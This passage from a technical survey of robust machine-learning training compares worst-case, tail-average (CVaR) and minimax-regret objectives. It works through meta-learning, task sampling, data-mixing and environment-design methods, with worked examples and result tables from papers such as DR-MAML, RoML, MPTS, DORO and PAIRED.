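$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j\le K}\ell_j\Big]=\int_0^1 K u^{K-1}\,Q(u)\,du.$$

With $K=1$, every quantile has weight 1, which is average-case training. A larger $K$ shifts weight towards the hardest tasks, but no task gets more than $K$ times its ordinary frequency. The hardest share $s$ of tasks gets $1-(1-s)^K$ of the updates. The table shows this fraction for the hardest 1 per cent of tasks, and the solution in both versions of the 99-to-1 example.

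| $K$ | Updates on the hardest 1% | $w$, odd task 1 in 100 | Mean loss at that $w$ | $w$, odd task 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.049 | 0.0114 | 0.000005 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.395 | 0.158 | 0.00005 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |

The rule takes into account how often a task appears. When the odd task is one in a hundred, the learner reaches the min-max answer of 0.5 at a batch size of $K=69$. When it is one in a million, the batch size must be about 693,000.

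The batch size determines how cautious the learner becomes, although engineers usually choose it to suit their hardware. Doubling the batch to keep a processor busy also nearly doubles the weight on very rare, hard tasks.

Batch size matters for the complaint by Wang and colleagues, who understood TR-MAML to train on the worst task in each batch. Their experiments used batches of 4 tasks for photographs, 16 for alphabets, and 50 or 25 for sine waves. Training on the worst of 4 tasks would give the hardest 1 per cent of tasks only 3.9 per cent of the updates, which is hardly extreme. On the sine waves, where 5 per cent of the training tasks were hard, training on the worst of 50 would give those tasks 92 per cent of the updates.

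### The worst k of N

Updating on a single task is noisy, so it makes sense to keep several. Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, proposed a family of objectives that can do this for an agent that is unsure what effects its actions will have. The policy with the best expected result may risk intolerably poor performance, and they looked for practical ways to compute policies that limit that risk. A k-of-N objective draws $N$ possible versions of the world and scores the policy by its average result over the $k$ worst. The 1-of-1 objective is the mean, and the 1-of-$K$ objective is the worst-of-$K$ rule.

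The weight at quantile $u$ is $N/k$ times the probability that fewer than $k$ of the other $N-1$ draws are harder, so it can't exceed $N/k$. If $N$ grows while $k/N$ stays the same, the weight approaches a step function that is zero below a threshold and $N/k$ above it, which gives the tail average.

When batches are small, selecting the hardest tasks in each batch also lets in some easier ones. Suppose a trainer wants to train only on the hardest half of all tasks, and keeps the hardest two of every four. Some batches contain three or four tasks from the easier half, so at least one of those is kept, and the hardest half receives only 81 per cent of the training. Keeping 8 of 16 raises this share to 90 per cent, and keeping 20 of 40 raises it to 94 per cent.

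### Minimising the tail average

The tail average looks awkward to minimise, because the set of tasks in the tail changes as the learner changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed this difficulty by adding one variable, a threshold $\xi$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\min_{\xi}\;\Big\{\xi+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i\,\max\big(\ell_i(\theta)-\xi,\,0\big)\Big\}.$$

Only losses above the threshold enter the sum. Raising $\xi$ by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces each excess in the sum by the same amount. Because the sum is divided by $1-\alpha$, the two effects balance when a share $1-\alpha$ of the tasks lies above $\xi$, so the best threshold is the value-at-risk. Learner A from the first section has losses of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 12. With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\xi=4$, the excesses are 1, 3 and 8, which add up to 12. Multiplying by each task's weight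 of 0.1 and dividing by 0.3 gives 4, and adding the threshold gives 8, which is A's tail average. Thresholds of 3 and 7 give higher values, 8.33 and 8.67.

At $\alpha=0$, the best threshold is at or below the smallest loss, and the formula gives the mean. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the best threshold moves up to the largest loss, and the formula approaches the worst case. A trainer can minimise over $\theta$ and $\xi$ together, and if the losses are convex in $\theta$, the combined problem is convex too.

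In the 99-to-1 example, the odd task makes up one thirtieth of a 30 per cent tail, so the learner outputs $w\approx0.033$. Its mean loss is about 5 per cent above the minimum, and its loss on the odd task falls only from 0.98 to 0.93. A 10 per cent tail gives $w=0.1$. A tail of 2 per cent or less gives $w=0.5$ again, because the odd task can then take half the weight. A broad tail does little for a single rare task, but it suits a learner that does badly on a sizeable share of its tasks.

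Any task's weight can rise by at most a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$, so the choice of $\alpha$ can be based on how much more frequent hard tasks might become. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ covers a doubling, and $\alpha=0.9$ covers a tenfold rise.

### How DR-MAML works

Wang and colleagues applied the tail average to MAML and called the result DR-MAML, for distributionally robust MAML. Each round of training has five steps:

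1. Draw a batch of tasks.
2. Adapt the shared starting point to each task with one gradient step.
3. Measure the loss of each adapted learner on fresh examples from its task.
4. Estimate the value-at-risk as the $\alpha$-quantile of the losses in the batch.
5. Update the starting point using only the tasks at or above that estimate.

Unlike TR-MAML, the method doesn't need weights that carry over from one batch to the next. In the published code, one line selects the tasks. With 50 tasks and $\alpha=0.7$, for example, it keeps the 15 with the highest losses, which approximates the 30 per cent tail.

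Wang and colleagues prove that the updates lower the tail average until they reach at least a local minimum, provided the estimated quantile is accurate enough. An error in the quantile overstates the tail average by at most $(2-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ times that error. This factor is 3 at $\alpha=0.5$, 4.3 at $\alpha=0.7$ and 21 at $\alpha=0.95$, so the bound loosens quickly as the tail narrows. The proof also assumes that losses vary continuously across tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for image classification, where accuracy can take only a finite number of values.

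### What DR-MAML gained

Each cell of the table gives results for MAML, TR-MAML and DR-MAML, in that order. The tail is the worst 30 per cent of tasks for sine waves and the worst half for images. The sine rows use the original figure of 2.82 for TR-MAML's worst error with five points, not the misprinted 2.28.

| Test | Mean | Tail average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 5 points, error | 1.02, 1.09, 0.89 | –, 1.79, 1.76 | 3.89, 2.82, 2.91 |
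| Sine, 10 points, error | 0.66, 0.77, 0.54 | –, 1.27, 0.96 | 2.57, 1.68, 1.70 |
| Alphabets, 5-way, training (%) | 98.4, 97.4, 97.1 | 96.9, 96.5, 95.1 | 82.4, 95.0, 84.0 |
| Alphabets, 5-way, new (%) | 93.5, 93.1, 93.7 | 91.6, 91.3, 92.1 | 82.5, 85.3, 84.1 |
| Alphabets, 20-way, training (%) | 99.2, 92.2, 99.6 | 80.9, 87.2, 84.8 | 33.9, 82.4, 57.9 |
| Alphabets, 20-way, new (%) | 67.6, 74.3, 74.6 | 60.4, 68.5, 66.4 | 49.7, 58.4, 51.0 |
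| Photographs, training (%) | 70.1, 63.2, 70.2 | 63.2, 62.1, 67.2 | 48.0, 60.7, 63.4 |
| Photographs, new (%) | 46.6, 48.5, 49.4 | 44.6, 46.6, 47.5 | 44.7, 45.9, 47.1 |

On sine waves, DR-MAML achieved nearly all of TR-MAML's improvement in the worst case and had a lower mean error than both TR-MAML and MAML. Its mean error was 18 per cent lower than TR-MAML's with five points and 30 per cent lower with ten. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower mean error than MAML's to the shift between training and testing. This is plausible, because large waves were far more common in testing than in training. If all the hard waves fall in the 30 per cent tail, they get a sixth of the training, more than three times their share of the training tasks. The result doesn't show that tail training improves the mean when the mix of tasks is the same in training and testing.

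On 20-way problems, TR-MAML's tail average was higher than DR-MAML's by 2.4 points on the training alphabets and 2.1 points on new ones. On the worst alphabet, its lead was 24.5 points in training and 7.4 points among new alphabets. Wang and colleagues say they were surprised that DR-MAML had not optimised the tail well. A likely reason is that a method can only keep tasks that appear in the batch. If DR-MAML drew alphabets the way MAML did, rather than equally often as TR-MAML did, the smallest ones almost never appeared, and no rule for choosing among the 16 drawn tasks could help them. On 5-way problems, DR-MAML had the lowest tail average of the three methods on the training alphabets, although it was trained to improve this measure.

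The tail figures again need some caution. For MAML on new photographs, the worst half of tasks averages 44.6 per cent, below the worst task's 44.7, which is impossible within a single evaluation.

DR-MAML's approach had a clearer advantage in two further tests. On the random curves, tail training avoided the overly wide error bands of worst-case training. Its mean log-likelihood was −0.21, about the same as with average-case training, and its worst score of −0.74 was the best of the three methods. In the robot test, where TR-MAML had failed badly, DR-MAML's mean reward was −15.3 against MAML's −16.6, and its tail average was −21.6 against −24.2. The two methods' worst rewards were about equal.

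### Beaten on its own measure

TR-MAML is trained to perform as well as possible on the worst training task, but in the photograph results it scored 60.7 ± 1.6 per cent on that task, while DR-MAML scored 63.4 ± 0.2 per cent. Both used the same kind of network. If the settings that DR-MAML found were also available to TR-MAML, then TR-MAML had not minimised its own objective.

TR-MAML gave up 6.9 points of mean accuracy compared with MAML, but at least part of that loss wasn't needed for worst-case protection, as with learner B. DR-MAML did better on the worst training task without losing any mean accuracy. The random-curve results suggest the same, though they come from randomly drawn test curves rather than a fixed list of training tasks.

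But the comparison isn't quite fair. Wang and colleagues took the photograph scores for MAML and TR-MAML from the earlier paper and built the image version of their own method on a separate MAML code base, so differences in the code may explain some of the gap. Rerunning all three methods in the same code would show how much. TR-MAML also minimises loss rather than errors, and a learner with lower loss can still make more errors.

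The paper's other comparison avoids most of these problems. It trains the same learner with softmax weights in the style of group DRO, which count every task in the batch but give harder ones more weight. On the training photographs, this gave a mean accuracy of 67.0 per cent and a worst-task accuracy of 56.6, against 70.2 and 63.4 for keeping the hardest half. The paper calls the advantage on photographs insignificant. That fits the results on new photographs, where the gaps were at most half a point, but not the results on the training photographs. On sine waves with five points, the softmax version had almost the same mean error, 0.91, but its worst error was 3.57, against 2.91 for keeping the hardest half.

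### Setting the share to keep

Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by watching mean performance during training, which favours values with good mean performance. On sine waves, the choice made little difference up to about 0.8. Above that, DR-MAML's mean and tail errors moved towards TR-MAML's.

On photographs, every measure dropped sharply once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.5. Noise is a more likely cause than extreme caution. Each batch has only four tasks, and the published regression code rounds the number of kept tasks down. If the image version does the same, any $\alpha$ slightly above 0.5 keeps one task instead of two, so each update depends on a single problem. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that updates from so few tasks are unstable and that the quantile estimates are poor. Extreme caution is unlikely because, even when only the hardest of four tasks is kept, the easier half of all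 tasks still gets about 6 per cent of the updates.

A bigger batch isn't always better. On sine waves, the mean error first fell as the batch grew, then rose. The paper attributes the fall to better quantile estimates and the rise to a known weakness of simplified meta-learning methods with large batches. There was no clear trend on images.

### Smoother quantiles

A threshold estimated from a handful of losses is crude. Lv and colleagues replaced this estimate with one based on kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell curve around each observed loss, adds the curves and reads the quantile from the total. In their test on sine waves, the error in the threshold shrank as the batch grew, and the kernel estimate was closer to the true threshold.

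The improved method, DR-MAML+, gained little on photographs. On training tasks, its mean rose from 70.2 to 70.4 per cent and its worst task from 63.4 to 63.8. On new tasks, the mean rose from 49.4 to 49.9 and the tail average from 47.5 to 48.1. Lv and colleagues attribute the small gains to the small batch. This is plausible because a better threshold changes only how many tasks pass, not their order, and a batch of four allows few different selections. On sine waves, DR-MAML+ had the best mean and tail average with five points, but with ten its mean error was slightly higher than DR-MAML's. In a robot test with 80 goals, the rewards improved by 0.4 on average and 0.5 in the tail, both within the margins of error.

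The method's theory is weaker than it looks. Lv and colleagues give an upper limit on the kernel estimate's error that shrinks to zero as the bell curves narrow. But the kernel estimate then turns into the crude one, whose error doesn't vanish. Their bound on tail loss for new tasks includes a term, $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the largest possible loss, that doesn't shrink as the batch grows. At $\alpha=0.5$, this term alone equals the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing at the settings they used.

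The larger burden is evaluating tasks that the method then discards. At $\alpha=0.5$, it has to evaluate twice as many tasks to update on the same number. This is tolerable when the tasks are sine waves, but when a robot must attempt each task or a large model must process it, evaluation can make up most of the work.

### Drawing hard tasks more often

Discarding data hurts most in reinforcement learning, where results are already noisy. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) studied agents that must work out from experience which task they face and then adapt to it. The researchers first tried the direct approach, training only on the tasks in the tail.

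In ordinary reinforcement learning, the tail consists of the agent's worst attempts, and changing the policy also changes how likely those attempts are. This can bias the usual low-noise estimates of the gradient so badly that they point the wrong way. Greenberg and colleagues proved that the bias disappears when the tail consists of tasks, because the agent's policy doesn't affect how often each task comes up. Using only the worst 5 per cent of tasks still makes the variance of the gradient estimate about 20 times as large as using them all.

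Their remedy, RoML (Robust Meta RL), changes which tasks the agent practises. The trainer describes the task distribution with a few adjustable numbers, such as the average amount of rain. After each batch, RoML finds the tasks with the lowest returns and shifts those numbers so that similar tasks come up more often. It corrects for this oversampling when it estimates the cutoff for the worst returns under the original distribution. The agent trains on every task it attempts. Even when the target is the worst 5 per cent of tasks, RoML fits the sampler to about the worst fifth of each batch, because 5 per cent of a batch would be only one or two tasks, too few to give a reliable signal.

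The table gives the mean return, where higher is better, on the worst 5 per cent of 1,000 test tasks for a simulated running cheetah. The tasks differ in target speed, body mass, body shape, or one of three random sets of ten physical properties. The baseline is VariBAD, a standard method trained to maximise average return.

| Tasks differ in | Average-case | Tail only | RoML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −202 | −897 | −184 |
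| Mass | 1,072 | 38 | 1,259 |
| Body | 835 | 76 | 935 |
| Ten properties, set a | 1,126 | 120 | 1,227 |
| Ten properties, set b | 1,536 | 141 | 1,697 |
| Ten properties, set c | 988 | 81 | 999 |

Training on the tail alone failed completely on all six, even after many steps. Greenberg and colleagues suspect that too few tasks were left in each update. They also judged each task by a single trial of two episodes, so some of the "hardest" tasks may just have been ones where the agent did unusually poorly by chance, which may have contributed to the failure.

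RoML had a better tail return than its baseline in all 18 experiments, which also covered a humanoid, a four-legged ant and a second baseline, PEARL. Some of the gains are too small to be meaningful, such as 1,141 ± 27 against 1,140 ± 33. The mean return rose in only 5 of the 18 experiments, so protecting the tail often lowered average performance here.

In one navigation test, an agent has to cross a map quickly without falling into an abyss, and rain makes the short route over a bridge slippery. The agent trained for the average case learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell. Both tail methods trained for the worst 1 per cent of weather, and their agents took the long way round. That route is slower on every dry day, but RoML's mean return stayed competitive because it avoided the falls, which are very damaging.

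RoML requires control over which tasks the agent practises and a good description of how they vary. If the adjustable distribution has a single peak, RoML can oversample only one region, even if the hard tasks lie at opposite ends of the range. Rare tasks that resemble no others also remain hard to find, because the sampler relies on similar tasks to locate them.

### Predicting difficulty before running the task

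Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, tried to avoid the wasted trials altogether. Their method, MPTS, describes each task by numbers the trainer knows in advance, such as a wave's amplitude or a robot's mass. After every round, it uses the tasks just attempted to train a small model that predicts the learner's loss from those numbers. It then draws a large pool of candidate tasks, scores each by its predicted loss plus a bonus for uncertainty, and runs only those with the highest scores. Because of the bonus, the learner also tries tasks whose loss the model predicts with little certainty.

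The predictions are rough but useful. On sine waves, their correlation with the true losses stayed between 0.4 and 0.8, declining as training went on, probably because the selected tasks became more alike. Training with MPTS took 14 per cent longer than average-case training, while measuring twice as many tasks and dropping half took 70 per cent longer. In tests with CLIP, a large pretrained image model, MPTS needed 1 per cent more time and memory, while measuring and dropping tasks needed 33 per cent more time and 61 per cent more memory.

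In those image tests, MPTS had higher mean accuracy than average-case training on all six datasets, by 0.4 to 1.7 points, and better tail results. In reinforcement learning built on MAML, mean performance mostly stayed level or fell slightly.

The pool size works like $K$ in the simplest rule. Choosing from twice as many candidates as the learner will attempt aims at the hardest half, and choosing from eight times as many aims at the hardest eighth. On sine waves, larger pools helped at first, but the eightfold pool made results worse. Wang, Xiao and colleagues think the learner then concentrated too much on a small region of the tasks. Because the predictions take little compute, a trainer can use a huge pool and could easily slip back into something close to worst-case training without noticing.

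### Better predictions and the Lunar-Lander result

MPTS chooses tasks for the current learner using what it learned from losses recorded before the learner's latest update. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) show in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* that this lag adds an error that can grow in proportion to the size of the training step and can reverse which of two tasks looks harder. Their version, ICRPM, takes the most recent batch of tasks and losses as input and learns to predict the losses one step ahead. It trains on the last few batches, with less weight on older ones. They prove that predicting ahead shrinks the lag error to the order of the step size squared, but the proof assumes that the model succeeds at the hard part, which is tracking how losses drift.

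The table shows the mean return on the worst 10 per cent of test tasks in five simulated control problems, over ten runs. Higher is better. "Hardest half" measures twice as many tasks as it trains on and drops the easier ones, like DR-MAML. "Reweighted" is a form of group DRO.

| Training | Cheetah, speed | Walker, speed | Reacher | Lunar-Lander | Ergo-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case | −209.9 | −34.2 | −31.1 | 185.5 | 70.1 |
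| Hardest half | −195.5 | −26.0 | −26.5 | 96.8 | 72.9 |
| Reweighted | −206.4 | −42.8 | −30.7 | 93.7 | 70.2 |
| MPTS | −184.0 | −27.9 | −33.2 | 251.8 | 75.7 |
| ICRPM | −180.2 | −1.5 | −27.8 | 265.8 | 78.3 |

ICRPM had the best tail results in four of the five problems. In an ablation on Lunar-Lander, a simpler network that also looked one step ahead still beat MPTS, while MPTS still did worse when given the same longer history. The look-ahead therefore seems to matter more than the network design or the extra data. On the walker problem, ICRPM took 8 per cent longer than average-case training, and keeping the hardest half of each batch took 34 per cent longer. Qi Wang co-wrote the DR-MAML, DR-MAML+, MPTS and ICRPM papers, so RoML is the main evidence here from a separate group.

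In Lunar-Lander, a spacecraft must land with an engine whose strength varies from task to task. Keeping the hardest half of each batch and reweighting both produced tail returns about half as high as average-case training did, even though they were meant to help on the hardest tasks. The differences are nearly twice their standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them, though it can't be ruled out. On the worst half of the tasks, the hardest-half method had a return of 184.2, compared with 243.0 for average-case training.

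The MPTS paper reported the same failure and attributed it to unsolvable tasks. The loss on an unsolvable task stays high whatever the learner does, so a rule that selects high-loss tasks keeps choosing it. If a tenth of all tasks were unsolvable, they would make up a fifth of the hardest half and all of the hardest tenth, so training only on the hardest tasks would increase their share of the training set.

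The later results suggest a different version of this explanation, in which the weakest engines were probably too hard for a learner that hadn't yet mastered landing with stronger ones. With ICRPM, the worst tenth of the test tasks still returned 265.8 on average, close to the 285.3 for the worst half, so very few of them can be unsolvable. The tail returns of the two failing methods also varied far more between runs than ICRPM's, with standard errors of about 37 compared with 2, which suggests that in some runs the learner never landed reliably. A trainer can't tell from a high loss whether a task is neglected, impossible or just too hard for now, which is one reason some samplers choose tasks of medium difficulty.

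## Measuring loss against what was achievable

If the answers in a task's data are noisy, even the best learner has some loss on that task, called its irreducible loss. Training on the worst raw loss can then push a learner towards a task where it has little left to gain, regardless of how common that task is.

Suppose the odd task among the 100 has noisy answers that average 1 and have a variance of $c$. Its expected loss is $(1-w)^2+c$, while each of the other 99 tasks still has a loss of $w^2$. For $c$ up to 1, min-max training makes the two equal, which happens at

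$$w=\frac{1+c}{2}.$$

| Noise $c$ | Min-max $w$ | Loss on each of the 99 tasks | Loss on the odd task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Once $c$ reaches 1, the learner fits only the odd task. Compared with $w=0.5$, this lowers the odd task's loss from 1.25 to 1 and quadruples the loss on every other task. Average-case training gives $w=0.01$ for any $c$, because adding a constant to a loss doesn't change which $w$ minimizes the mean.

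Regret is the loss minus the lowest achievable loss, which is $c$ for the odd task, so the regret on that task is $(1-w)^2$. Minimising the largest regret gives $w=0.5$ again. Regret corrects for noise but doesn't account for how often a task comes up, so the result is 0.5 even if the odd task comes up once in a million uses.

### Savage's rule

Leonard Savage proposed minimising the largest regret in 1951, as an alternative to Wald's rule. For a learner with many tasks, this means

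$$\min_\theta\;\max_i\;\Big[\ell_i(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}\ell_i(\theta')\Big].$$

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) applies the rule to learners whose data may change after training. In its first example, a learner must estimate a mean as either 0.3 or 0.6. The data are either always 0.1 or fair coin tosses scored 0 or 1.

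| Answer | Loss, constant data | Loss, coin | Regret, constant data | Regret, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

The worst-case rule picks 0.6 over 0.3 because the largest loss is 0.26 at 0.6 and 0.29 at 0.3. But 0.25 of the loss on the coin is unavoidable noise, and choosing 0.6 lowers the coin loss by only 0.03 while raising the loss on the constant data by 0.21. Minimax regret picks 0.3 because it counts only the avoidable loss.

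Their other example favours the worst-case rule, and it also illustrates an old objection to Savage's. There are three models and two possible distributions of the data. (The 0.51 stands for any number slightly above 0.5.)

| Model | Losses | Regrets with all three models | Regrets without model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.6 | – |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51, 0.4 | 0.51, 0 | 0.01, 0 |

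With all three models available, minimax regret picks model 2, although model 3 is almost as good under the first distribution and far better under the second. Without model 1, minimax regret picks model 3. The worst-case rule picks model 3 either way. Neither rule picks model 1, so its presence arguably shouldn't affect the choice between the other two.

The objection matters in training because the set of available models is partly arbitrary. Adding a larger network that fits one task perfectly but is useless on the rest raises every other model's regret on that task. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that overfitting can produce such benchmarks.

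The method's regret under every permitted distribution provably approaches the lowest achievable worst-case regret as the amount of data grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to $B/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $B$ is the largest factor by which the adversary can raise an example's weight. If $B$ grows tenfold, keeping the gap the same size therefore takes about a hundred times as much data. The method also has to find the best model for each distribution it considers, and its running time grows with the square of $n$, which is a serious obstacle for large networks.

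Agarwal and Zhang describe a related objective that combines regret with frequencies by minimising the average loss while keeping the regret on every distribution within a limit, much as Hodges and Lehmann capped the maximum risk. With a limit of 0.36, the learner in the 100-task example outputs 0.4, however noisy the odd task is.

### Excess loss in multi-task and language-model training

Machine-learning papers often call regret "excess loss" or "excess risk". *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024) trains one model on several tasks and weights each task by its excess risk. Methods that balance raw losses can badly hurt performance on a clean task to bring its loss level with that of a task with many wrong labels. Excess losses, by contrast, can all approach zero if the model can fit every task. Since the lowest achievable loss is usually impossible to compute, the method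 estimates the excess with a Taylor approximation, which extrapolates from the shape of the loss around the current parameters.

Language-model developers face the same problem when they decide how much of each kind of text to train on. Some text is inherently harder to predict, so a high loss on it doesn't mean that the model needs more of it. *DoReMi* (2023) chooses the mix by worst-case excess loss. *DataFlex* (2026) lays out its three steps:

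1. Train a small reference model on the default mix of text.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, while an adversary moves weight towards the domains where the proxy's loss most exceeds the reference model's.
3. Train the full-sized model on the resulting mix, which stays fixed.

An earlier method compared the model with a simple table of word pairs. DoReMi instead uses a reference model of the same size and design as the proxy, which puts their losses on a similar scale. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) shows that the weights in the second step can swing widely because the measured losses are noisy. DoReMi uses the average of these weights over the whole run.

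*DomainPilot* (2026) puts the total computation at three times that of ordinary training, which would be right if all three models were the same size. In DataFlex's main tests, the two small models had 0.5 billion parameters each and the final one had 1.5 billion, so the total would be about 1.7 times that of ordinary training if all three were trained on the same amount of text.

However, the reference model is not the best achievable model. If the default mix contains little of some domain, the reference model does badly there too, so the excess loss looks small. This baseline can therefore hide the neglected domains that worst-case training is supposed to find. Suppose the lowest achievable loss in a domain is 2.0, the reference model reaches 2.6 and the proxy reaches 2.7. The measured excess is 0.1, although better training could lower the proxy's loss by 0.7.

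### The worst gap in meta-reinforcement learning

*Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdMRL, which minimises the largest gap between the best possible return on a task and the return the agent achieves after adapting. The tasks have the same physics but different goals. For example, a simulated ant may have to run at different target velocities. The adversary can't rely on raw returns because the best possible return varies with the target. DRATS uses a similar gap to choose which tasks to practise.

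AdMRL learns a model of the physics and uses it to find a policy for the current task. It then trains that policy further on real attempts and treats the improved policy as the best achievable. The gap in performance between the two policies shows how much the physics model's errors matter on this task. AdMRL uses gradients to change the task to widen this gap, then repeats the process.

On a grid of 36 target velocities, AdMRL had a smaller worst gap than versions of the same method that drew their training tasks at random. The random versions did well on moderate velocities and poorly at the edges of the range. AdMRL also had a higher average return than MAML, despite training on 10 or 20 tasks rather than 150. But AdMRL had an advantage in that comparison because it receives the formula for each new task's reward, while MAML has to infer the goal from experience.

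### Wrong labels and outliers

Regret helps with noise that is spread over a whole task or group, because the noise raises the best possible learner's loss too, but it doesn't help when the adversary can pick out single examples. A large network can memorise a wrong label, so the lowest achievable loss on that example is close to zero and its regret is nearly the same as its loss. In the earlier example, where the odd task's target was mistyped as 100 instead of 1, minimax regret still gives $w=50$.

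Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, show how much damage such examples do. They trained classifiers on COMPAS, a set of records for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Training on the worst part of the data gave lower and much less stable accuracy than average-case training, both overall and for the worst demographic group. They then trained an ordinary classifier, removed the 200 examples it fitted worst, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, worst-case training became accurate and stable. When they flipped a fifth of the remaining labels at random, worst-case training became unstable again, while average-case training got only slightly worse.

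The flipped labels are better evidence than the data removal, because removing the worst-fitted fifth of the data probably also removed some correct but difficult examples, which would make the task easier for any method.

DORO does this trimming during training. For each batch, it

1. sorts the examples by loss,
2. ignores the share $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses, and
3. minimises the tail average, or a similar worst-case measure, over the rest.

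The learner therefore trains on hard examples but not the very hardest. The table shows the worst group's accuracy, in per cent, for training methods that did not use group labels.

| Data | Average-case | Tail average | Tail average with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA (portraits) | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

On COMPAS and CivilComments, tail training without DORO's trimming did slightly worse than average-case training on the groups it was meant to protect. DORO had the best worst-group accuracy on all three data sets, though the confidence intervals overlap on CivilComments. On CelebA, tail training without DORO cut mean accuracy from 95.0 to 82.8 per cent. Group DRO lost 2 points in the tests by Sagawa and colleagues, where the adversary could choose only among known groups.

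Zhai and colleagues chose the settings and final models by their accuracy on the worst group in held-out data. This requires group labels, which the method is supposed to do without, and they report that choosing well without these labels is very hard.

Trimming can also discard the cases that robust training is meant to protect. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent, DORO could drop the one odd task in the 100-task example, and the learner would output 0. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8 per cent of the data, so 1 per cent trimming could in principle remove all of it. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked at $\varepsilon=0.5$ per cent and then fell. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

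### Mazes that nobody can solve

An adversary that builds its own tasks can make the irreducible loss arbitrarily large. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents to find a goal in mazes designed by a second program. When they rewarded the designer for making the agent fail, it walled off the goal. An agent learns nothing from such a maze. In theory, the worst-case rule also can't distinguish between policies, because every policy scores zero in the worst case.

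Their method, PAIRED, rewards the designer for regret instead. It estimates regret with a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes as the agent being trained, the protagonist. Each round has four steps:

1. The designer places the walls, the goal and the starting point.
2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
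4. The designer and the antagonist train to raise this number, and the protagonist trains to lower it.

If the maze is unsolvable, both agents get zero and so does the designer. Because faster solutions earn more, the designer does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the designer has to build harder mazes.

Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes designed by people, with ten attempts in each of five runs. In a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 per cent of attempts and agents trained against the reward-minimising designer did so in 10 per cent. Agents trained on random mazes did not reach it in any attempt. In a harder maze called Maze, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 18 per cent of attempts, and the other agents never reached it.

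Minimax regret provably finds a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that any success is worth clearly more than any failure. But PAIRED reaches minimax regret only if its three programs settle into an equilibrium, which is not guaranteed.

Later methods mostly replaced the trained designer with a store of levels (individual environments). Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates random levels and trains the agent on those with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) note that these methods generally beat trained designers, but find that random generation fails in larger environments, where useful levels are too rare.

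### Regret that the agent cannot reduce

Measuring loss against the best return on each level still leaves a problem if no single agent can achieve all those returns. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at one end of the crossbar. The agent can't see which end, and gets 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. It can only guess, so its average return is at best 0. An agent that knew where the goal was would get 1, so the regret is 1 and training can't reduce it.

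In the ordinary mazes used by Beukman and colleagues, the agent can earn a reward of at most 0.9, so its regret there is never above 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, where regret stays higher, and the agent never learns to solve the ordinary ones. They call this regret stagnation.

Like the tasks in the 100-task example, the T-mazes conflict because they have different right answers and the agent can't tell them apart. More generally, some regret is unavoidable exactly when no single action is best in every situation that fits what the agent has observed (*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, 2026). A more accurate summary of the observations can't remove this regret, because the observations don't contain the missing information.

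ReMiDi, Beukman and colleagues' remedy, trains the agent on the highest-regret levels for a fixed time, then moves on to levels that the agent can tell apart from the first ones. This later training changes the agent's behaviour only in situations that the earlier levels can't produce. In theory, this keeps the worst regret as low as before and improves the agent's performance on the remaining levels.

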